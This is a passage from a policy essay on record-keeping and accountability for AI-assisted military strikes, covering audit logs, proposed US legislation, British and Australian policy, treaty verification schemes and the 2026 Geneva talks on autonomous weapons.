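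A random sample can reveal widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single crime. If the reviewer samples 300 strikes out of 17,000, the chance of including any particular strike is less than 2 percent. The reviewer should therefore also read the record of every strike in which residents, journalists or groups such as Airwars have reported civilian deaths.

### Who should do the checking

A reviewer needs independence from the people under review, clearance to read the records, and the power to obtain them and act on what they contain. How well the usual candidates meet these requirements differs a lot, and the details vary between countries.

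| Auditor | Independence | Clearance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Low, since senior officers may be reviewing their own orders | Full | Can discipline people and change procedures at once |
| Inspector general | Moderate, since the office usually belongs to the defence ministry | Usually broad | Can demand documents and recommend changes, but rarely punish |
| Cleared parliamentary committee | Independent of the military, though members have party interests | Limited to some members and staff, who cannot tell the public what they read | Can question ministers, withhold money and change the law |
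| Court | High | Depends on national rules for secret evidence | Can compel evidence and impose penalties, but only once somebody brings a case |

The chain of command understands the work best and can act fastest. But in the British case, the lead investigator wanted to recover the server immediately, and a senior officer disagreed. The investigator was then instructed to "take no action" over the deletion. Overton (2026) describes similar allegations from October 2026 in *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*.

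An auditor may also fail for lack of staff, even if nobody obstructs the work. *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*, from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, summarises a review by Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, who found the investigation poorly led and inadequately resourced.

An inspector general is further from the decision but may depend on the force's own figures. In 2015, three American inspectors general sent Congress a report that used the Air Force's public data. Military Times found that the Air Force later revised those data, sometimes adding more than 100 weapon releases to a single month. Inspectors therefore need direct access to the underlying records and the deposited hashes.

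Courts and judge-led inquiries can go much further. The British inquiry holds closed hearings for secret evidence, and Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026) notes that it has also published documents the public would not normally see. But the inquiry's work comes more than a decade after the raids. Even official reviewers can lack access to evidence, as BRFM's *Team reviewing alleged war crimes did not see key evidence* reported from the inquiry in November 2026.

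Cryptography can make sharing records somewhat easier. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted computer can give a reviewer the keys to some types of entry and withhold others. Software could also hash each field of a record separately, so that if the force removed an informant's name, a reviewer could still verify the rest. But the reviewer can't tell whether a missing field would have changed the conclusion, so somebody independent has to read the whole record of a disputed strike.

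Auditors also have to agree on what they are checking. Mökander and Floridi (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and went through an independent AI audit. The main difficulties were organisational, such as setting the audit's scope and getting decentralised departments to use the same standards. The dispute over what counts as an airstrike suggests a military would have similar trouble.

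No auditor in the table is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. An inspector general could sample records every month, and a parliamentary committee could hold the hashes and receive the results. The committee could publish the number of defective records without describing any strike. Allegations of crimes would go to prosecutors and courts outside the chain of command. Brundage and colleagues recommended research into how to fund third-party audits of AI. Funding matters here too, because a ministry that pays its auditor can also cut the auditor's budget.

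### What militaries object to

One objection is that an enemy could capture the equipment and read the log. The evolving keys largely protect older entries, but an enemy who takes over the machine while it is writing an entry may be able to read or alter that entry. A captured launch computer may also contain maps and signal libraries, which the force has to protect whether or not it keeps records.

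Forces may also lack the bandwidth to send records from the field. Streaming all the video would be impossible in many places, but a deposit needs only 32 bytes. For units with no data link, Schneier and Kelsey describe setting up a log by courier or by reading about 22 digits over a voice line. *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs* (Kelsey and Schneier, 1999) reduces the data a remote reviewer needs for verification.

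Even a short message may be too risky under radio silence. Two nearby units connected by cable could store each other's latest hash, so that anyone who later rewrote one log would also have to rewrite the other. None of these methods works for a munition that loses contact and then destroys its own log on impact.

Adding records takes little computing time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it could add 17,000 records in about ten seconds. Video storage and cleared reviewers would cost much more than the computing. But investigating without good records is expensive too. By September 2026 the British inquiry had cost £58 million without publishing findings (Overton, 2026, *£58m and counting*). The earlier police investigation had cost £10 million. Better records would have saved only part of this money, because hearings would still have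 been necessary.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached refused to answer questions. If every note can become evidence in a trial, an analyst may stop writing "Don't know who lives there" and mention the doubt by telephone instead, or not at all. The commander would then know less, even though the log looked cleaner.

Automatic entries make the record less dependent on candour, since the software can store the time, the model version and what the screen showed without anybody's cooperation. A full record also protects careful commanders, who can use it to prove that they asked for a second source. A force could hold separate safety reviews, as aviation does, and bar prosecutors from using what people say there. Victims' families might reasonably object if a confession in such a review prevented a trial, so the protection should cover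 only the statement and leave the record available to a court.

Even with these measures, people may stop writing down their doubts. A force could test this by introducing the log in some units before others and comparing how often analysts in each group record a reason not to strike.

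## What do states require of their own forces?

Soldiers at war are unlikely to build a detailed log on their own initiative, so someone above them has to require it. The requirement usually comes from the defence ministry, through internal policies that it can change without asking parliament. The United States has published more of these policies than most countries, and in 2026 members of Congress tried to turn some of them into law.

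### What the Pentagon asks of itself

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This requirement mostly concerns how engineers build a system. An auditor investigating the strike on the house could use it to request the model's training data and test reports, but it would be of little help in establishing what the commander saw on the screen at 14:06. The principle also does not specify which personnel are relevant, how much understanding is appropriate, or how long anyone must keep the documentation.

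Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is more specific about control than about records. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

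The directive also focuses auditing on the system rather than on individual attacks. A manufacturer could open its code and data to the Pentagon's engineers and still deliver a munition that stores nothing about the signal it attacked. The directive doesn't list what a weapon must log during an attack or give anyone outside the department a right to read the log. Because it is a policy on weapons, it also does little about software that proposes a target for a person to approve.

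In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with different priorities. It directs the department to field the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. The strategy doesn't abolish record-keeping, but it makes rules that exist only as policy harder to rely on. If testers need six weeks to examine a new model, they will have to cut the testing short or miss the 30-day deadline.

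Congress has already put some limits on this freedom. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The act also creates a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. An assessment framework can establish whether a model is good enough to buy, but not who approved a strike with it.

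### What the Senate bills would record

In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI, four of which deal directly with accountability. Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026 would set design and record-keeping requirements. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and focuses on the chain of command. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would create an oversight system for high-consequence uses. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's RAIDA Act relies mainly on certification and testing.

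Kelly's bill has the clearest language on records. Systems would have to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack. This test is sensible because it judges the record by what a reviewer needs. For the house, target selection data would presumably include the video clips and the phone matches, and operator actions would include the approval after eighty seconds. A reviewer could also argue that the force should have kept the screen layout, because nobody can judge the approval without knowing that the report of children was under an unopened tab.

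The department could still dispute what the clause requires, because the clause doesn't define "relevant" and it is unclear what "decision logic" means for a neural network. The bill sets no retention period, so a force could comply for a year and then delete its records. It also doesn't require a tamper-evident log. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a manufacturer might well say it is impracticable for the munition to transmit its last signal match before impact.

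Kelly's bill also calls for a way to take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system, but with the same qualification, "when appropriate given system design". Some exception is needed because a munition with no working radio link can't receive a command. But this one is loose enough to cover a weapon whose designers never planned for a human to intervene.

Just Security describes the other three bills in less detail. Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence AI, and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This could have helped with the house if the software had flagged its input as unfamiliar. Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. Without that distinction, a log might show that a target was added to a list but not whether an analyst or a program added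 it. The Coons and Reed bill would generate test results and certifications, mostly before a system reaches the field, so an investigator would learn a lot about the munition from them but very little about what the colonel did.

### Who would answer, and who could look

To address the problem of many hands, Schiff's bill would, according to Just Security, require a designated commander who is accountable under military and international law for each engagement or class of engagements. Kelly's bill instead defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation, supervise the weapon, stop it and ensure that its use is lawful.

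The two definitions can lead an investigation to different people. When the munition dived at 07:21, nobody had been able to reach it for more than eleven minutes. Under Schiff's rule, the colonel would still answer for the launch. Under Kelly's, an investigator would first ask whether the weapon's design gave anybody enough control, which could lead back to the officials who bought it. An investigator would want to use both definitions, because a named commander with no real control is a scapegoat, and if no commander is named, nobody is obliged to stop the weapon even when several people can.

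Kelly's bill leaves inspection almost entirely to Congress and the Pentagon's own testing chief, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, after independent testers had tried to jam and deceive it. A significant software update would require new tests. The defence committees would receive regular reports and, at least twice a year, a classified briefing on incidents. Operators could report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. These measures would improve oversight of programmes and trends, but the bill doesn't entitle a court, an inspector general or a victim's family to examine the record of a particular strike.

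The other bills also give Congress a role. Gillibrand's would let the department delay notifying Congress about some high-consequence AI capabilities when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. Coons and Reed's would exempt certain weapons from legal and review requirements if the Secretary of Defense finds them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, people supervise them continuously, and Congress is notified of the intended use and does not object. Congress could in effect block an exemption, but it would be relying on the department's description of a weapon that legislators had probably never seen tested.

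Showing that a system is safer than the alternative is also harder than it sounds. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would allow a waiver of its limit on autonomous weapons only if the system's error rate does not exceed that of trained human operators. Just Security reports that in early testing Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent in snow. Maven has had years to improve since then, but a single average would have hidden the effect of snow, so a waiver should specify the test conditions behind the error rate.

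### The 2027 defence authorisation bill

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets American defence policy, and smaller defence bills often pass only as part of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted these Democratic approaches into the base text. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the draft's supporters evidently did not see records and human control as obstacles to buying more autonomous weapons.

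The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its AI provisions are less detailed than the Senate committee's. The four sections below matter most for accountability.

| Section | What it covers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647 | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | Human supervision and a means of stopping the system; records of target selection data and logic; reviews and realistic tests; a repository of incidents |
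| Senate 1653 | Any weapon system, autonomous or AI-enabled | Regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command |
| House 1502 | AI systems in the department | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House 1524 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI that materially influences decisions on force | An update of Directive 3000.09 that deals with auditability, traceability, human responsibility, testing and training |

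The House's section 1524 would probably make the biggest difference to decision-support software. It would extend the directive to systems used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation" (weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target). This would include the software that nominated the house. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change". He said that traditional planning involves many people with different expertise checking one another's work, while the reasoning of an AI planner is almost impossible to follow. If software replaces some of those planners, people will need a record of its output to do some of the checking that the planners used to do by arguing with one another.

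The House's section 1524 lists the subjects the Pentagon must cover but lets it decide the content. The department could meet the "auditability" requirement with a sentence like the ones it already has. The Senate's section 1647 is better on this point because it specifies keeping target selection data and logic. It also divides systems into two risk tiers and sets a required level of human judgment for each. A combined law could use the House's scope and the Senate's list, and add a record of what the human did, as in Kelly's original bill.

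The Senate committee also prohibited some uses, including AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Unlike Slotkin's bill, the prohibition allows no waiver. But a department that can decide what human judgment is "appropriate" in each case may not need one.

None of the four sections had become law by 9 December 2026. Just Security had expected both chambers to pass their versions in July and then negotiate, but in mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. Both chambers released new texts on 8 December. The House text provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies an agreed bill, but Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*,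 reported that the two sides could not agree on a compromise.

It is therefore unclear which of the four sections will survive. Negotiators can remove a provision from the final defence bill even when both chambers have voted for something similar, and here the chambers had chosen different methods. Incident reporting seems easiest to reconcile, since both the Senate committee and the House wanted it in some form. The scope of the directive and the list of required records are more likely to cause disagreement because they would affect nearly every strike that software helps to plan.

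### The case for flexibility

Officials have a serious reason to avoid precise rules about human control. In a 2018 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. A ship may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, and it could be sunk if a person had to approve each defensive shot. A planned attack on a building leaves hours for checks. A single rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the building. Kelly's bill reflects this difference and would not prohibit systems that intercept incoming threats, as long as their design includes human supervision.

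A second concern is that rules outlast the technology they were written for. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he also worried that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. For example, a law requiring a human to check every item in a target file might make sense in 2026 but waste effort by 2029 if the software then made fewer mistakes than the checker.

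Speed can also save lives on the side that has it. A force that finds a missile launcher ten minutes sooner may prevent the launch. This is the best argument for Hegseth's 30-day deadline, since an enemy may be using an AI model released last month.

These arguments are much stronger against rules on control than against rules on records. Automatic logging wouldn't delay the shot at the incoming missile. Records matter more when commanders can choose how much human judgment an attack needs, because a reviewer can't check whether that choice was appropriate without knowing what the commander did. Writing down reasons does take time, but a law could let people do it afterwards in an emergency.

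Bender's worry about outdated rules does apply to the list of fields, since a list Congress wrote in 2020 would probably have left out prompts to language models. It would be reasonable for the law to fix the purpose, the retention period and who may inspect, and for the department to update the technical fields each year. By this standard, the House's approach leaves too much to the department. Kelly's comes closer but lacks the retention period.

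Some supporters of the bills think the legislation would also help the military. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told reporters that Congress was responding to concern among the public and allies. Tsotniashvili said in an article republished by Small Wars Journal that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous systems killed civilians and there was no clear human decision-maker. Allies that share intelligence or bases with the United States have an interest in knowing who made the decision.

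### Records without enough people to read them

Just Security criticises the proposed rules for giving little guidance on what information to keep so that someone can reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, support an investigation or explain a death to the victim's relatives. The rules also concentrate on the final decision to attack, although an analyst may have used AI weeks earlier to study how people move around a neighbourhood. That analysis may shape later decisions without anyone treating it as a use of force.

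The links with investigations of civilian harm are also weak. Civilian harm is not on the list of events that people must report to the incident repository in Kelly's bill. The repository would collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and failures between people and machines. It would also collect cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it, which is valuable because near misses can expose a fault before it kills anyone.

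Suppose the software used in the strike on the house worked as its engineers intended but identified the wrong target because of an old phone record. One official might report this as a target selected against the commander's intent, since the commander never meant to attack a family. Another might decide that nothing had malfunctioned and send the case to the staff who handle civilian casualties. If the second official prevails, the engineers may never hear about it. The simplest fix would be to require that every credible report of civilian harm from an AI-assisted strike also go into the repository automatically.

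It is also unclear who would do this work. Since 2021, the Pentagon has developed policies for preventing and investigating civilian harm, with staff to help commanders understand where civilians are and to learn from past strikes. Just Security reports that the resources for carrying them out have fallen drastically since early 2025, though the policies remain on paper. Kelly's bill would establish by law a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office to coordinate investigations. According to the article, this part of the bill is not connected to the parts about AI, so the office would have no special access to the repository.

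A statute can't by itself make an office effective, and this is also a problem for the testing office. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered large staff cuts there, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee nevertheless wants this office to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. With a third of the money, the office might test fewer weapons, test them less thoroughly or accept the manufacturer's results, and the certificate could look the same in each case.

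The scale of recent campaigns makes the shortage worse. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or 425 a day. If a careful review takes two hours, as assumed earlier, reviewing every strike would take 850 hours a day, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. A 5 percent sample would need five or six people. A military with a budget above a trillion dollars can afford that, which suggests that the cuts reflect priorities more than the cost of reviewing.

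None of the bills limits how quickly a force may approve targets. Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist limits on the pace of operations. A cap would be hard to write into law, since a general facing an invasion may have good reasons to exceed it. Congress could instead require the department to report how many target nominations each approving officer handled per hour. An officer who handled sixty would have spent an average of one minute at most on each, which would raise doubts about the quality of the review even if every record looked complete.

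### Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute on military AI and relies on internal policy. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence published ethical principles stating that "human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established". Weapons that identify, select and attack targets require "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording. In November 2024, the ministry turned the principles into a more practical directive, JSP 936. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

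This gives a British investigator a good place to start when asking why the ministry accepted a system into service. It would reveal less about an individual strike, because a project's risk assessment is finished long before the commander sees a target. JSP 936 also gives outsiders no right to demand the records, because it is the ministry's instruction to its own staff. A court or public inquiry might still use it as evidence of what officials should have done.

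Australia's Defence AI policy of March 2026 relies more on a named individual, the Accountable Officer. This officer answers for a function, such as detecting vehicles in drone video, and may hold the post through hundreds of operations, whereas the commander in Schiff's bill answers for an attack or a class of attacks.

An Australian investigator looking into the strike on the house would quickly find the person responsible for the software, but might still have to work out who was responsible for the strike. An American investigator under Schiff's bill would have the opposite problem. A force could easily record both names. The records might then show, for example, that the Accountable Officer had warned against using the tool on houses and that the warning never reached the commander.

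Both countries' policies have the same weakness as the Pentagon's existing rules, because the minister or the department can revise them and the people who write them also supervise those who follow them. But internal policy can take effect immediately, unlike a bill in Congress. Britain has had JSP 936 for two years, while the American bills were still under negotiation in December 2026. An imperfect directive may therefore produce more useful records than a better law that hasn't passed, provided units follow it.

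### China, Russia and Israel

Much less is public about the rules in China, Russia and Israel. China has taken the diplomatic position that weapons should remain under human control and that people should stay responsible for their use. But its military has not published a directive like 3000.09 or JSP 936, so outsiders can't tell who has to approve an AI-assisted strike, what the software stores or whether anyone reviews it. Because China is generally secretive about military procedures, the lack of a published directive doesn't show whether detailed internal rules exist.

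Russia has disclosed slightly more. Its defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, which Russian diplomats have described in treaty talks. They place responsibility on the official who sets the weapon's task and orders its use, which sounds similar to the colonel's position in the munition example. But the Russian position includes no public requirement to keep the order or show it to anyone outside the chain of command.

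The Israeli military has defended its use of targeting software by citing internal directives, which it has not published. In 2024, it said these directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own restrictions. Journalists have reported a very different practice with Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to Just Security's summary of their accounts, operators often treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions. Both accounts could be true, because analysts may skip checks that the directives require. To find out how often this happened, a reviewer would need to know how long each analyst spent on a name and how many names they rejected, but Israel has not released those figures.

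## Could decision records verify an international agreement?

Outsiders cannot check Israel's account of how its analysts used Lavender. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, and its parties would have even less reason to trust each other. Suppose two rivals agree that a person must approve every attack by an armed drone. Their drones have the same airframe, camera, radio and missile, but one country's software waits for an operator to approve each target, while the other's attacks whatever matches a stored profile. Inspectors could not tell these drones apart from satellite images or by standing next to them.

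Inspecting a weapon's software would help only until the next update. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software. A state could also show inspectors the permitted program and load a different one after they left. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such option exists, and expected states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew, but armies that now depend on drones would be unlikely to agree to it.

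### Sealing a record of each attack

In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking that a person controlled each attack, instead of checking that no weapon could attack without human control. The treaty they proposed would require a human decision for every use of force by a robotic weapon, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells.

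Under this scheme, the operator's console works only with physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. When the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the system saves the segment of data leading up to that moment. This record includes the video and other information on the screen, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the codes from the keys. The state keeps the record without showing it to anyone.

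The state deposits only the record's hash and the time of the command. A tamper-proof device on the console stores both. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. Inspectors from an international organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times into a central archive.

A second glass box on the drone receives the same hash and time over the radio link and records when the drone fires. If the operator gives the command at 10:15:02 and the drone fires at 10:15:09, the records are consistent with human control. If the drone had fired at 10:14:58, that command could not have caused the shot. If the drone's box contains no hash from any console, the drone may have attacked without a human command, though a broken box would look the same.

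An inquiry begins when there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. The organisation asks the state for the record of that attack, checks it against the archived hash, and lets the state reveal only the relevant details. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) suggested adding a quota of random checks, so that a state could not assume that an attack that drew little attention would never be investigated.

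The inquiry can establish that the record is the one the state sealed at the time, that the command came before the shot, and that somebody used the commander's and operator's keys, but not who held those keys. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

The loitering munition from the earlier example would be illegal under this treaty, since nobody commands its final attack. The commander approved the strike on the house, so the keys and times in that record would be in order. But Gubrud and Altmann also want commanders to have enough information to recognise civilians "without relying on machine assessment". A commander who approved a label and a score would fail that test, and the saved screen would show it. Most of today's decision-support software would fail too, so it would be very hard to persuade states to accept this part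 of the treaty.

If the archive leaked, an enemy would also learn how often a force attacks and at what hours, because each hash comes with the time of an attack. The scheme's designers overlooked this when they wrote that a leak would reveal only strings of gibberish. To hide this pattern, the state could deposit one combined hash a day, as with the parliamentary clerk described earlier, but inspectors would then have to open the records to learn the exact time of each command.

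### A state that cheats

The hashes work well against a state that edits its records after an attack, but they do little to stop it from sealing a false record in the first place. The state could let software choose the targets and have an inattentive soldier press the button each time, which would pass the key and camera checks. It could also let software press the button and generate the video of the soldier's hands. Faking a convincing video for every attack would have been very laborious in 2013, but AI models can now do most of the work. The glass box wouldn't detect the fake, because it seals whatever data the console supplies. Building the camera into the box would make the video harder to fake, but it would also put secret images inside a device that foreign inspectors handle.

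A simpler way to cheat is to leave attacks out of the archive. All remotely operated weapons would have to be registered with the organisation, but a state could keep some unregistered drones without glass boxes. Suppose it makes 5,000 drone attacks in a war and hides 50 of them. Random checks of the archive would never find those 50, because the archive would have no record of them. Investigators would have to start with craters and wreckage and look for attacks that have no entry. If they documented 200 of the 5,000 attacks at random, they would have about an 87 percent chance of including at least one hidden attack (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

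That figure is too optimistic, since a state would hide attacks in places investigators can't reach. Investigators would also have to prove who launched the drone, which is difficult when both armies fly the same commercial model. And the accused state could reply that jamming or a crash had destroyed the entry. One missing entry is therefore weak evidence. But if 2 percent of ordinary attacks had no entry and 40 percent of those that killed civilians had none, accidental loss would be unlikely to explain the difference.

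Even a scheme that worked perfectly would detect a violation only after the attack. A state could comply through years of peace and switch its whole fleet to autonomous operation when a war starts. Gubrud and Altmann answer that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal on a large scale. That answer is weaker now that engineers can do so much of the testing in simulation. Gubrud still expects the risk of exposure to deter states. It might deter a state that is striking suspected militants abroad and cares about its reputation, but a state that fears imminent defeat has little reason to worry about a later inquiry.

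### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

Nuclear safeguards also begin with records that a state keeps about itself. Each plant records how much uranium or plutonium it holds, receives and sends out, and the state reports the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then compare the figures with the material:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

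If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. That may be measurement error, but the plant has to explain it. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the storage rooms.

Inspectors have caught false records with this method. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated that the separation had taken place several times over a longer period. The analysis could contradict the records because the plutonium's composition depended on what had actually happened to it. The method worked less well for material that a state never declared. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a bomb largely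 outside the inspected facilities, and inspectors kept finding the declared material in order. States later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

Physical measurement has also solved a problem like that of the two drones. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because their warheads differed. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would universally accept.

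A human decision leaves no residue to measure, so an inspector of drone attacks would need several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missile stocks | How many missiles a force has used | States keep stocks secret, and small drones are too numerous to count |
| Wreckage | Where a weapon hit, its type and sometimes its serial number | Both sides may use the same type |
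| Radio signals | Whether a drone was in contact with a console | A signal doesn't prove that a person sent it, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no radio |
| A captured drone | What its software could do | The enemy usually finds it, and other drones may run different software |
| Satellite images and witnesses | When and where an attack happened, and whom it harmed | Neither can show how anyone decided to attack |

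Missile stocks are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors could compare them with the attack records, as in the depot check described earlier. But a treaty would require states to reveal their stocks to rivals. The United States and Russia accepted limits and inspections for nuclear warheads under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. They are unlikely to be more open about ordinary missiles during a war.

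Radio signals come closest to showing human control. If several independent receivers had detected no signals from a radio-controlled drone for ten minutes before it attacked, the state using it would have trouble claiming that an operator had just approved the target. But near a front line, most receivers belong to the two armies, and each has a reason to accuse the other.

Other proposals rely on something countable in the AI industry itself. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training. Inspectors would keep track of the chips, as they do of plutonium under nuclear agreements. This could help verify a limit on very large models, which need thousands of specialised chips. It wouldn't help much with drones, because a targeting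 program can run on a single cheap chip.

### Promises without inspectors

States have so far agreed on principles that each applies to itself. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Under the declaration, endorsing states should make the data, design procedures and documentation of their military AI "auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so each state's own staff do the auditing. The declaration is not binding, and an endorsing state doesn't have to show other states anything.

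The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The 2024 Seoul summit agreed that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government set up, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report's advice to militaries, which no state has to follow, is to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, which is also the idea behind audit-by-design.

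These documents could make national records better and more alike. None of them would let a rival find out whether the records exist.

### How traceability fared in Geneva

The most detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

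In early 2025, the draft covered "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability", which Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, counted among the core elements of effective rules. The version of 18 December 2025, published as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer contained these terms and did not require states to keep records of attacks. Its closest provision said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated the law of war. Each state would therefore investigate itself, and the text did not specify who should receive the report.

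By July 2026, all four terms were back in the draft, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. The final session began on 31 August. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan said the terms belonged together because people can judge an attack in advance only if the weapon behaves predictably and reliably, and investigators can establish afterwards who was accountable only if traceability and explainability are built in.

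Before Pakistan spoke, Russia had said that it did not understand what the terms meant in practice and that accepting them without definitions would be a problem. It also wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it considered interference in states' internal affairs. The United States had "serious concerns" about the four terms and offered wording that kept only reliability. It would keep the investigations paragraph if "must" became "should", because it regarded such mechanisms as good practice, not a legal obligation. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability but saw no agreed definition of traceability. Türkiye objected that nobody can absolutely guarantee how a learning system will behave, and asked to add "adequately" before "predictable and reliable".

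Russia and the Emirates raised a fair objection about definitions. "Traceable" could mean that an engineer can find the training data, or that an investigator can find out who ordered a particular attack. A short list of required fields would have answered this objection better than repeating the word. But Russia's objection to the investigations paragraph is weak because, as Pakistan pointed out, the paragraph left the choice of procedure and institution entirely to each state.

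On 3 September, the chair circulated a new draft that clarified the disputed terms and cut the paragraph on investigations to "the essence that is needed", according to that day's United Nations transcript. Switzerland, Brazil and Canada described the draft as a possible compromise, and Switzerland and Brazil warned against weakening it further.

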